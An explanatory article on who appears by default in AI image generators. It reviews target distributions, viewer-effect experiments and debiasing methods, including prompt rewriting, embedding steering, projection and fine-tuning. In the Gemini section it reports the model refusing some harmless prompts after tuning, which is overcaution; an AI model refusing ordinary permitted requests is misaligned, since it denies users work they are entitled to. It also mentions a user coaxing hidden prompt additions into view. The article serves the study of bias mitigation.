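This is good evidence that the system can spread pictures across skin tones, but not that it can match the makeup of a country's workforce. The job statistics use racial categories, but Nizam and Davis measured skin tone because they didn't think anyone could reliably read race from a picture. They therefore had no direct measure of how closely the pictures matched the statistics. The language model may also find the wrong figures or misreport the right ones.

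For the prompt "a person suspected of a crime", Nizam and Davis rejected arrest records as a target because they partly reflect policing, and used equal shares of the six skin types instead. That is sensible, but the same objection would apply to the figures for doctors, since job statistics partly reflect schooling and hiring. If the cases differ because a false picture of criminals does more harm, then the choice of target depends on the likely harm as well as on whether good statistics exist.

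User choice has two further limits. Most people who type "a nurse" won't choose a target, so the designer still has to provide a default. The user's choice also affects other people, such as the employees and customers who see a company's brochure but had no say in the setting. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that someone could use the system to exclude a group, for instance by asking for a brochure in which everyone is White.

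### What one user sees

A target describes a large batch, but a user may see only one picture or a handful. If each picture is independent and women's share is p, the chance that n pictures all show men is (1 − p)ⁿ. For four pictures, the chances are:

| Women's share in the default | All four show men | All four show women |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 20% | 1% |
| 50% | 6% | 6% |
| 87.3% | 0.03% | 58% |

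If a generator's pictures of chief executives match the sex ratio of the workforce, one in five users who ask for four pictures will see only men, and may reasonably suspect that the model never draws women in the role. If its pictures of nurses match the workforce, more than half of users who ask for four will see only women. Even with a 50/50 split, one in eight sets of four will show only one sex. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one woman, a user would need eight pictures if the generator draws women 33% of the time and five if it draws them 50% of the time.

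A program that returns several pictures together can avoid this by assigning them in fixed numbers, as Nizam and Davis do. With a target of 50%, a set of four would always show two women and two men. A small set can't match every target exactly, though. With a target of 33%, the program would have to round to one woman in four. Fixed numbers also don't help someone who asks for a single picture. That person sees either a man or a woman, and the target applies only across many users.

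An overall share can also hide differences between prompts. A generator could meet a target of 50% women by always drawing men for "a chief executive" and women for "a company boss". Anyone who used only one of these phrases would see only men or only women.

### How pictures affect viewers

The choice of target matters more if pictures affect what people believe. Two sets of experiments suggest that they do, although both used search results rather than generated images.

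In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) first measured the gender balance of Google Images results in 2020 for thousands of occupations and social roles, on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). For 685 occupations that they could match to American labour statistics, the average was 0.08 (54% male) in the workforce and 0.15 (about 57% male) in the pictures.

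Guilbeault and colleagues then ran an experiment with 423 Americans. Each person looked up 22 occupations from a list of 54. Some used Google Images and others looked for written descriptions in Google News, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. After each search, participants rated which gender they most associated with an occupation, on the same scale from −1 to 1. The researchers measured how far the ratings were from 0 in either direction.

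Ratings in the picture group were on average 0.06 further from 0 than in each of the other groups. This effect is modest, but it was much larger for some occupations. The rating for "model" was −0.32 after text and −0.62 after pictures. The groups differed partly because written descriptions often don't mention gender. But pictures seem to have had an additional effect, since people who uploaded a picture of a man or woman gave stronger ratings (0.41 on average) than people who uploaded a text that mentioned gender (0.35).

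Participants also took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how readily people link men with science and women with the arts. The picture group showed a stronger link than the control group, but its difference from the text group could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.09). The researchers treat these results as only suggestive. The main limit for our purposes is that everyone in the picture group used ordinary search results, so the experiment can't show what would happen if the pictures had a different mix of people.

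In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) varied the mix of men and women shown for four jobs that most Americans don't know: chandler, draper, peruker (wigmaker) and lapidary. For each job, 130 participants saw a page of pictures in which either 90% or 50% of the people were men. These proportions matched what Google returned for "person" in countries with high and low gender inequality. Before and after seeing the pictures, participants said whether someone in the job was more likely to be a man or a woman. They then chose between a male and a female applicant.

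Before seeing any pictures, participants mostly answered "a man". The balanced pages increased the share of "a woman" answers by about 19 percentage points, to 58%. The mostly male pages left answers roughly where they had started, with 31% answering "a woman". Participants also chose the female applicant about 24 percentage points more often after the balanced pages.

In a second experiment, with 137 people, Vlasceanu and Amodio compared pages showing 90% men with pages showing 70% women. The mostly female pages moved answers towards women by about 32 points, and the mostly male ones moved them towards men by about 11. So pictures can create a stereotype in people who didn't start with one.

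These effects are large partly because the jobs were unfamiliar. Someone who has never heard of a peruker has to rely mostly on the pictures, whereas most people already have firm ideas about nurses. *Representativeness and face-ism*, a paper on gender in image search, cites a 2015 experiment by Kay in which search results shifted people's perceptions of the gender mix in more familiar occupations by about 7%. Vlasceanu and Amodio also asked participants the same question shortly before and after showing them the pictures, so some may have guessed the purpose. The hiring choice was imaginary, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

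The experiments are a reason for designers to care about the default, but they don't establish which mix of people it should show. If 90% of perukers were men, participants who answered "a man" after the mostly male page would have learned something true. Balanced pictures would have made them more open to hiring a woman but less accurate about the trade. A picture book in which half the nurses are men involves a similar trade-off, as does a default for chief executives.

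### Whether leaving sex unstated is neutral

Perhaps a model could avoid the question by not giving a character a sex. That is hard in a photograph but easy in English prose, so stories are a useful test. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six language models complete short stories about a talking animal. Each story began with the animal saying it must go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen. The researchers collected 23,800 stories across seven animals and four settings, and classified each main character by its pronouns.

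The comparison set was 1,327 stories by people, mostly readers of a data-journalism site, who had completed almost the same sentence with the river as the setting.

| Stories | "It", "they" or no pronoun | "He" | "She" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% |
| Models, river | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| Models, all settings | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% |

The models left the animal's sex open more often than people did. In the river stories, the share of male characters was about a fifth lower than in people's stories, but the share of female characters was nearly four fifths lower. Among characters given a sex, a quarter were female in people's stories and 8% in the models'.

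Finkley and colleagues conclude that relying on neutrality can amplify male characters and nearly erase female ones. The near-erasure of female characters is well supported, but the amplification of male ones is doubtful, because in the closest comparison models wrote fewer male characters than people did. It is also unclear whether neutrality caused the loss of female characters. OLMo 3, an open model, left sex unstated in 85% of its stories, more than any other model, yet 3.2% of its characters were female, the second-highest share. GPT-5.1 left sex unstated least often, in 33% of its stories, and only 1.8% of its characters were female. If neutral wording removed female characters, we would expect the opposite pattern.

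The way developers tune their models may explain this result. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suggests that companies use neutral language to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases. The study could not test her hypothesis because it had no versions of the models from before tuning. Animals are also a special case, since "it" is the ordinary pronoun for a bear but would be insulting for a nurse.

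Even a character without a stated sex may not seem neutral to a reader. Vlasceanu and Amodio's participants assumed that people in unfamiliar jobs were men before seeing any pictures, and children may likewise imagine a bear as male when its sex isn't stated. Finkley and colleagues didn't ask readers what they imagined.

An illustrator can leave a bear's sex open, but to do the same for human roles, a designer would have to use silhouettes or figures seen from behind. Whether that was neutral would depend on which pictures the designer replaced. If a generator drew 100 bosses, 25 of them women, and the designer obscured 20 of the women and 15 of the men, the remaining pictures would show 60 men and five women.

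## Changing who appears by changing the prompt

*Debiasing* is any change to data, weights, internal representations or prompts meant to shift a default distribution. Changing the prompt is usually the easiest kind, because it requires no training and no changes to the image model. A program can append a fixed phrase, so that "a nurse" becomes "a nurse, from diverse gender groups". It can also have a language model rewrite the request, perhaps as "a middle-aged man in blue scrubs checking a patient's drip". Or a developer can change how the language model handles every request by editing its *system prompt*, the standing instructions it receives along with the user's words.

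All of these depend on the image model following the added words. If a program adds "woman" to half of its requests and "man" to the other half, and the model always follows them, the pictures will divide evenly whatever the default was. But Qwen-Image often fails to follow requests that go against a strong default. At the rates Dai and colleagues measured where its default was strongest, a program that asked for the stereotype and its opposite equally often would still get the stereotype in about 64% of its pictures and the opposite in 27% or 28%. That split is far from even, though it is a large change from the default, which showed almost only the stereotype.

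### OpenAI's approach since 2022

In 2022, OpenAI changed how DALL·E 2 handled prompts that describe a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter" (*Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*). OpenAI wanted the pictures to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately, which amounts to a resident target with the whole world as the place. After the change, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI didn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

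OpenAI didn't explain the technique either, but Andy Baio, a Twitter user, soon found a clue. Baio entered the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding these words to the end of some prompts, which would explain why they appeared on the signs.

With DALL·E 3, a language model took over this job. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT expanded vague requests into detailed prompts before sending them to the image generator. In an early trial, most of the people in the pictures looked White, young and female, so OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's instructions to make its prompts specify more varied people.

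This caused new problems. Early versions sometimes changed details the user had given, added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. Describing one person could also change how another looked. In a test prompt about a woman playing the violin beside a guitarist, calling the guitarist Asian made the violinist look Asian too, but calling the guitarist African had no such effect.

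OpenAI scored several versions of the system on how closely they followed its guidelines for rewriting prompts. The scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another. Tuning the instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and having a second language model revise the prompt raised it to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience.

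The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reproduces ChatGPT's instructions, which also required it to translate requests into English. Translation can drop an attribute that the user specified. The German "eine Krankenpflegerin" means a female nurse, but the usual English translation is "a nurse", which doesn't specify gender.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-4o's built-in image generator, gives the company's most detailed figures on who appears when a prompt doesn't specify a person's demographics. OpenAI tested prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", and generated 20 pictures from each.

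| Prompts about one person | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| People who looked male | 86% | 79% |
| People who looked White | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that produced both men and women | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |

The newer model did better on every measure, but results for individual prompts were more lopsided than the overall share of men suggests. If each prompt had produced men 79% of the time, fewer than 1% of the sets of 20 pictures would have shown only one sex (0.79²⁰ ≈ 0.009), but 54% did. A user who repeated the same prompt would therefore often see only one sex, even though a user who tried many different prompts would see both.

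These figures also show DALL·E 3 drawing mostly men, although OpenAI had described its default in 2023 as mostly female. OpenAI was describing the model before it tuned the rewriting, and based the description partly on what trial users had asked for. The later figures came from a list of test prompts. Either difference could explain the conflict.

OpenAI says its data don't imply a single correct balance. It wants the model to show "a relevant range of possibilities" instead of always choosing the most common group, and eventually to take account of where the user is. The model could then use the user's location when a prompt doesn't name a place, but OpenAI would still have to decide whether the images should match the people who live there or the people who do the job.

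OpenAI's two most recent system cards don't discuss who appears when the prompt doesn't specify the person's characteristics. *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, both concentrate on blocking harmful pictures. The 2025 figures describe a model OpenAI has since replaced, so they don't show what its current models do by default.

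### Gemini in February 2024

*Overcorrection* is a debiasing change that alters people's attributes when the prompt or history has already determined them, or that replaces one skewed default with another. The best-known case involved Google's Gemini app, which stopped generating pictures of people about three weeks after the feature launched.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company wanted the feature to work for users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or for people in a particular historical setting should produce what it describes.

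According to Raghavan, the model sometimes overcorrected because Google's tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became much more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless prompts. Google had not meant it to refuse to draw any particular group.

Raghavan doesn't say whether the tuning changed the prompts, the model's weights or both, so the episode is only a possible example of failed prompt rewriting. The missing exceptions would matter in all three cases. A rule that adds variety whenever a prompt omits race will treat "a nurse" and "the Apollo 11 astronauts" alike.

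In July 2025 President Trump used pictures like these to help justify an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. The order requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write those standards into their contracts. Because the order defines these models by their ability to answer in natural language, it applies more clearly to a chatbot that rewrites prompts than to an image model on its own. It doesn't set a target for the demographic mix of people depicted as nurses or in any other role.

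### Diversity phrases in historical scenes

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of error in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. Their test, DoFaiR, has 756 cases, each pairing a historical event with a group of people who took part in it. GPT-4o proposed the events and groups, then used Wikipedia passages to label which races or genders were present and which was most common. Two people checked 130 cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

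The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 to show the faces of representative people from each group. They then added one of two phrases that earlier studies had used to increase diversity. One asked for people "from diverse gender / racial groups". The other was "if all individuals can be [role] irrespective of their genders", or the equivalent for race. That condition is reasonable for nurses but false for the signatories of a particular document, whose identities are recorded.

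A classifier labelled each face with one of seven racial categories. The researchers counted a category as correct if it appeared in both the picture and the historical group or in neither. The table gives DALL-E 3's results for race. The table's last column, calculated from the paper's scores, is the average number of racial categories in the picture minus the number in the historical group.

| Prompt | Categories correct | Extra racial groups |
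|---|---|---|
| No added phrase | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "Diverse groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| "Diverse groups", with facts retrieved first | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| "If all individuals can be" | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| "If all individuals can be", with facts retrieved first | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Wan and colleagues report that the phrases reduced accuracy by an average of 11%, which appears to be a relative fall rather than 11 percentage points. For gender, the phrase "if all individuals can be" lowered DALL-E 3's score from 78.4% to 69.7%.

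The researchers also scored whether the most common race in each picture was the right one. This score fell from 77.4% to about 72%, close to the 71% a model would get by choosing the wrong main group every time. The scoring marks each of seven race categories separately. If a picture shows mostly Black people when the historical group was mostly White, those two categories are wrong but the other five count as correct, so the picture scores 5/7.

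Even with no added phrase, the pictures showed more racial groups than were present historically. Some of the excess may come from classifier errors, since a few mislabelled faces in a crowd would add groups that aren't in the picture. Such errors would inflate every row of the table, but they wouldn't easily explain why the added phrases made the results worse.

The fix is to find the facts before asking for diversity. A language model first identifies which races or genders took part in the event, using either its own knowledge or passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and the program adds this information to the image model's prompt. With retrieved facts, DALL-E 3 did better on race than it had with no diversity phrase. For gender, the same fix raised the score from 69.7% to 79.3%.

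The retrieval method had an advantage because its facts and the answers both came from Wikipedia. It might do less well on events that Wikipedia covers poorly. The models are also old. In a similar test in OpenAI's 2025 card, using prompts such as "the founding fathers", 4o image generation produced the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. OpenAI's test and DoFaiR use different prompts and scoring, so the 97% can't be compared with the scores in the table. It does suggest that obvious historical cases had become much less of a problem by 2025, at least for OpenAI.

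### Assumptions added by the language model

The language model that processes a prompt can also make the default more lopsided. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four image models that use a language model to process the prompt, including Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5, with four that use simpler text encoders. Each image model made ten pictures for each of 1,024 prompts, which were written at four levels of detail. The first level named a job ("a botanist"), the second added a demographic attribute ("an Asian botanist"), and the third added an action. For the fourth, a language model expanded the job into a long description.

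For attributes the prompt left unspecified, the researchers measured bias as the distance from equal shares, on a scale from 0 (every category appears equally often) to 1 (the most lopsided result possible). Image generators with a language model showed more bias than those without one at every level of prompt detail, but their images also matched the prompts better. Bias rose in both kinds of generator as the prompts became more detailed. "A female civil engineer", for example, often produced White women with blonde hair. So a program that adds "female" to prompts to vary gender may reduce variety in other attributes.

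The two kinds of model also had different designs and training, so comparing them can't show that the language models caused the difference. Removing the system prompt from a single model is a better test. This weakened the association with gender in the vectors that go to the image generator, but the pictures changed much less. The average bias score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA, and SANA's score for gender rose slightly. The researchers say that system prompts strongly influence the vectors and that this leads to biased images, but the scores fell so little that most of the bias seems to have other sources.

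A remedy called FairPro uses the language model to write a new system prompt for each request. The model identifies stereotypes it might apply to the user's prompt, then writes instructions to vary whatever the user left open. It then processes the original prompt under those instructions. For "a female data engineer", the sex should stay fixed while age and ethnicity vary. FairPro doesn't change the image generator itself, but the extra step makes generation about 5% slower for Qwen-Image and 23% slower for SANA.

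The next table shows the bias scores for the plainest prompts, which named only a job.

| Change | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| The same fairness instruction for every request | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| A rewritten user prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

A general instruction to be fair made the mix of people in both models' images slightly more uneven. Rewriting the user's prompt did little, perhaps because the rewrites were vague. For instance, "a doctor" became "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", where "diverse" describes the settings rather than the doctor. FairPro did best, probably because its instructions named the likely assumption in each case.

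But even Park and colleagues' best scores are much closer to the lopsided end of the scale than to equal shares. FairPro changed the mix of people most in SANA, but it also made SANA's pictures match these prompts slightly less well. SANA's text-matching score fell from 0.275 to 0.262, while Qwen-Image's stayed at 0.277. Since the researchers built their prompts from occupations, the results don't show whether FairPro would also change who appears in pictures of historical groups.

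### One instruction for a whole batch

A diversity instruction can also reverse a default instead of balancing it. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested five models on five occupations: chief executive, nurse, software engineer, teacher and athlete. They made ten pictures with a plain prompt and ten with a longer prompt that asked for a single person and then added "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch; avoid stereotypes". People labelled the pictures.

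| Model and job | Women, plain prompt | Women, diversity prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 Image, chief executive | 0% | 100% |
| Grok-2 Image, software engineer | 0% | 100% |
| Imagen 4, software engineer | 0% | 90% |
| Imagen 4, nurse | 100% | 40% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, athlete | 0% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, nurse | 100% | 100% |
| FLUX.1-dev, chief executive | 56% | 33% |

Of the 25 combinations of model and job, 15 showed only one sex with the plain prompt, eight only men and seven only women. With the diversity prompt, 13 showed only women and none showed only men. The instruction changed who appeared but hardly reduced the number of single-sex sets. Race sometimes flipped in the same way. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's nurses were all White with the plain prompt and all Black with the diversity prompt.

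The wording of the instruction may explain much of this. It calls for diversity across a batch, but the sample code that Raza and colleagues published requests pictures one at a time. A model drawing one chief executive has no access to the other nine pictures, so it can't balance the set. It can respond to the instruction by drawing a woman, but if it does so every time, it produces ten women. A program that assigns a woman to five prompts and a man to five in advance, like the target-based system that Nizam and Davis built, avoids this problem.

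With ten pictures per condition, a change from no women to ten is far too large to be chance, but the change for FLUX.1-dev's chief executives could easily be chance. DALL-E 3's results for the plain prompts are also hard to reconcile with other evidence. Raza and colleagues found that most of the people it depicted looked Asian and that women were the majority in four of the five jobs, whereas in OpenAI's own tests 90% looked White and 86% looked male. The two sets of prompts differed, and ChatGPT or the developer interface may have rewritten them differently.

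### Whether the revised pictures still fit

Changing the prompt can change much more than the person shown. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o rewrote 100 short prompts about nationalities, jobs and personal qualities. "A photo of a Bangladeshi person" became a request for a portrait of a confident, smartly dressed Bangladeshi person in a city. The original prompt left clothes, mood and setting open, but the rewrite specified all three and so replaced one narrow picture of Bangladesh with another.

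GPT-4o also scored the pictures by answering a list of questions about whether they reinforced a negative stereotype. The score is the share of questions it answered yes. For jobs, the score fell from 0.35 to 0.11. However, only two of the nine questions about jobs concerned gender and race. Others covered clothing, props, background and gestures, which viewers often rely on to recognize someone as a nurse.

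*Concept retention* is how well images still show the features that define a role after debiasing. A stereotype score that counts clothing and props can improve when concept retention gets worse. For example, if a nurse's scrubs and stethoscope disappear, the score may fall even though the person is the same. Something similar happened with "a photo of a felon", where the score fell from 0.77 to 0.33 but the new pictures seemed less like pictures of a felon.

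Barve and colleagues looked at the pictures themselves and found that the main person's sex and race often stayed the same. Musicians were still Black men with guitars, now at a public concert instead of in a studio. Dietitians were still all women. For "a CEO", the single White man in a suit was replaced by a varied group around a conference table, which leaves it unclear who the chief executive is.

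The researchers also interviewed 17 people in the United States, who chose between original and revised sets of pictures without at first knowing that a computer had generated them. In 153 comparisons, people preferred the revised pictures 72 times (47%) and the originals 66 times (43%), and had no clear preference in the rest. The difference is too small to show that people in general prefer either kind.

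Participants often said they wanted diversity but found familiar pictures more fitting. When they described what they expected to see, they talked mostly about settings, poses and clothes, and rarely about sex or ethnicity. For example, they described a scientist with a white coat, large glasses and a look of concentration, or a manager at a computer in business clothes. Their descriptions suggest that the person's sex could be changed and the picture would still seem to fit, as long as the work and its setting stayed recognisable. The comparisons can't test this, because many things differed at once in the revised pictures.

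### Knowing which stereotype to counter

A rewriter could leave the scene alone if it knew exactly which assumption to change. Dai and colleagues tested how much this knowledge helps, using the neutral prompts from IMPLICIT-Bench and the image model Qwen-Image. The benchmark records the stereotype that each prompt evokes. For "a mover helping with relocation", it records that people associate movers with men and lists "woman" as the opposite.

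In the first of two methods, a language model rewrote the prompt. Without a record to work from, it described the mover as "a professional mover assisting with a relocation, dressed in work attire", which adds clothes but doesn't address the mover's sex. With the correct record, it wrote "a mover helping with relocation, regardless of gender".

The other method, *embedding steering*, changes the vectors that the text encoder produces and leaves the words alone. The program encodes one text that states the stereotype and another that states its opposite, such as "a man mover" and "a woman mover" in the same scene. It then adds the difference between them to the vectors for the original prompt:

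$$e' = e + \alpha\,\left[\text{Enc}(\text{opposite}) - \text{Enc}(\text{stereotype})\right]$$

Here e stands for the original vectors and α sets the size of the push, which was 2 in the main tests.

Because a method could lower the stereotype score by drawing some other scene, the researchers combined two judgments about each picture. Y is 1 if the picture still matches the neutral prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and b is its stereotype score from 0 to 5. The combined score is

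$$S = 100 \times \text{average of } Y\left(1 - \frac{b}{5}\right)$$

A matching picture with a stereotype score of 2 earns 60 points, and a picture that doesn't match earns none.

| Method | Record of the stereotype | Average stereotype score | Pictures that match | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 3.39 | 87.5% | 27.4 |
| Rewriting | None | 3.01 | 76.4% | 26.6 |
| Rewriting | Retrieved | 2.85 | 77.1% | 30.3 |
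| Rewriting | Correct | 2.60 | 80.4% | 36.0 |
| Steering | Retrieved | 2.58 | 65.7% | 27.9 |
| Steering | Correct | 1.99 | 67.5% | 36.9 |

With the correct record, steering gained 9.5 points and rewriting gained 8.6. Rewriting lost 0.8 points when it had no record. In a real product nobody supplies the record, so the researchers also had the program search the benchmark's collection for the closest one. Rewriting then did best, with a gain of 2.9 points.

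The search found the correct record for only 40% of the prompts. When the researchers removed the correct record from the collection, so the program always used one from another prompt, rewriting lost 1.2 points. For a prompt about a long-serving army commander, for example, the relevant stereotype was that commanders are intimidating rather than kind, but the closest other record contrasted smart clothes with scruffy ones. A gain of 8.6 points in 40% of cases and a loss of 1.2 in the rest would average 2.7, which is close to the result.

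Steering with the correct record also lowered the share of pictures that matched the prompt from 87.5% to 67.5%. When a language model wrote the two contrasting texts freely, the stereotype score was the lowest of all, 1.01, but only 23% of the pictures matched the prompt. Rewriting kept more of the scene than steering and reached almost the same combined score, so it is the better choice for someone who cares about keeping what the prompt asked for.

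However, a method can get a higher combined score by replacing one lopsided default with its opposite than by producing an even mix. Suppose every picture matches its prompt. If half the pictures show the stereotype at full strength and the other half show none of it, the model would score 50. If it drew only women as movers, it could score 100.

The results also depend on which model scores the pictures. The vision-language model that scored them had also rewritten the prompts. When Dai and colleagues rescored 297 of the scenes with a different model, the methods with the correct record still reduced the stereotypes, but none of them significantly improved the combined score.

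## Removing a demographic correlate inside the model

Embedding steering does arithmetic on the vectors that stand for words, an idea older than today's image generators. In a word embedding, each word has a single vector, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. Differences between vectors can capture relationships, so "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that in vectors trained on Google News articles, "man" minus "woman" was also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". Among occupations, "homemaker" had the strongest link to "she", followed by "nurse".

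### Subtracting a gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to break the link between "nurse" and "she" but keep the one between "queen" and "she". They therefore listed the words that have a gender by definition, such as "brother" and "businesswoman", and exempted them. From pairs such as "she" and "he" they estimated a gender direction g, a vector of length 1. They then took the vector v of every other word and subtracted the part that lies along g:

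$$v' = v - (v \cdot g)\,g$$

The dot product v · g is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and it measures how far v points along g. After the subtraction it is zero, so "nurse" no longer leans towards "she" or "he" along g. Paid raters found fewer stereotyped analogies among those the new vectors produced, and the vectors still did well on standard tests of word meaning.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also described indirect bias, in which two gender-neutral words are close because both are associated with women. "Receptionist", for example, was closer to "softball" than to "football". They estimated that gender accounted for 67% of the link between "receptionist" and "softball", but none of the link between "pitcher" and "softball".

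Indirect links largely survive the subtraction. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 words that had leaned most towards women and the 500 that had leaned most towards men, and used a program to sort their altered vectors into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the subtraction. A classifier trained on 1,000 altered vectors predicted the original leanings of 4,000 other words with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%. For example, "nurse" had moved away from "she" but was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

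This is strong evidence that the association can remain even when the score along g is zero. But some of what remains may be legitimate. "Nurse" and "caregiver" belong together because nurses and caregivers both look after people, and anyone who knows that women hold most caring jobs could guess which gender "nurse" leans toward from the work alone. A program could prevent that guess only by also removing the information about what nurses do.

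### When the direction contains part of the role

The same problem can damage a picture. Suppose a prompt's vector has only two coordinates, which measure how strongly it calls for scrubs and how strongly it calls for a woman, and that "nurse" is (1, 0.8). If g is (0, 1), the direction contains only sex, and the subtraction leaves (1, 0), which keeps the scrubs and removes the lean towards women.

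Now suppose someone estimated g by comparing pictures of women with pictures of men, and more of the women were wearing scrubs. The direction might come out as (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1. Then v · g = 1 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.24, and

$$v' = (1,\ 0.8) - 1.24 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) \approx (0.26,\ -0.19)$$

The nurse vector v' has lost about three quarters of its scrubs component and now leans slightly towards men. But v' · g is exactly zero, so someone who checked only along g would miss both changes.

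Directions taken from real models also pick up content besides the intended attribute. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, built gender directions by encoding a job with and without a gender word and subtracting one vector from the other. When they used a direction from "mechanic" alone, the carpenters in the images stayed 96% male, while an average over ten jobs gave a roughly even split. This is probably because each direction also contains something specific to its job, and averaging cancels much of it. They also found that the directions for "male" and "female" partly point the same way, perhaps because either word makes it clearer that the picture contains a person.

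Attributes can also be linked to one another. In *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026), changing how many generated faces wore glasses also changed the mix of men and women.

### Why pictures need balance

A word can be equally close to "he" and "she", but a photograph of a nurse has to show a particular person. In the two-coordinate example, a program could give every picture the vector (1, 0), or it could give half of them (1, 0.8) and the other half (1, −0.8). The average is (1, 0) either way. With the first method, the prompt contributes nothing about sex, and the picture may show an in-between face or whichever sex the rest of the network tends to produce. With the second, about half the pictures should show women and half men, all in scrubs.

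Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, combine erasure with a random push towards a group. They start with short prompts that mention a group, such as "a lady playing computer", and encode them. A procedure called FairPCA then chooses a set of directions, the columns of a matrix P, by minimising

$$-\mathrm{Tr}(P^{\top}\Sigma P) + \lambda\,\lVert BP\rVert^2$$

Here Σ describes how the prompts' vectors vary, B has one row summarising each group, and λ sets how heavily group differences count. The first term rewards P for keeping the variation among prompts, and the second penalises it for keeping anything that separates the groups. For a new prompt with vector e, the program computes

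$$e'' = PP^{\top}e + \epsilon\,\delta\,\nu$$

The first part is the prompt with most of the group information removed. In the second part, ν points from the average prompt towards one group, δ is a random amount drawn from that group's training prompts, and ε scales the shift.

When Fu and colleagues removed the push, the method produced a clean-shaven firefighter, which they call "overly neutral", instead of a bearded one. Two pictures prove little, but the team's measurements support the same conclusion. On a scale from 0 (all one sex) to 1 (an even split), pictures scored 0.455 with the push, 0.167 when random noise in no particular direction replaced it, and 0.136 without the projection.

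The main test covered 100 occupations in Stable Diffusion 3, with 12 pictures per occupation. The next table compares FairImagen with the unedited model and with naming each group in an equal number of prompts.

| Method | Gender balance | Match with the prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.167 | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 0.771 | 0.541 |
| Groups written into the prompts | 0.732 | 0.766 | 0.586 |

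For a single job, a score of 0.167 corresponds to a 92/8 split and 0.56 to a 72/28 split. Independent pictures can't be expected to score a perfect 1, since fair coin tosses in sets of 12 would average only about 0.77. Writing the groups into the prompts produced the best balance and the highest quality score. Fu and colleagues treat this method as an upper bound because people had to design the prompts, but a program can add "male" or "female" to job titles automatically.

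Adding those words to every prompt can overcorrect. Fu and colleagues also tested prompts for which they considered a male default justified, including "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith". FairImagen still drew mostly men, whereas adding demographic groups to the prompts introduced some women.

That is a useful result, but FairImagen has no step that checks whether a default is justified. It applies the same projection to every prompt, so the men probably remained because the association was strong. "Nurse" also has a strong association, but its default isn't justified. The examples also differ, since a rule requires the pope to be a man, while the date in the blacksmith prompt only makes a man more likely. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well for prompts closely tied to a culture or a period.

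### Training towards a target

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) let the user choose a target distribution of demographic groups. The model generates a batch of pictures, a classifier estimates the demographic group of each person shown, and a loss function measures how far the batch is from the target. The training program then works backwards through the denoising steps to find small changes to the model that would reduce the loss, makes them, and repeats the process.

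The changes can be very small. Training five "soft tokens", which are vectors that act like extra words in the prompt but don't correspond to real words, greatly reduced the gender imbalance. The target can also be an uneven split. Shen and colleagues trained a model to show 75% young and 25% old people while also balancing gender and race.

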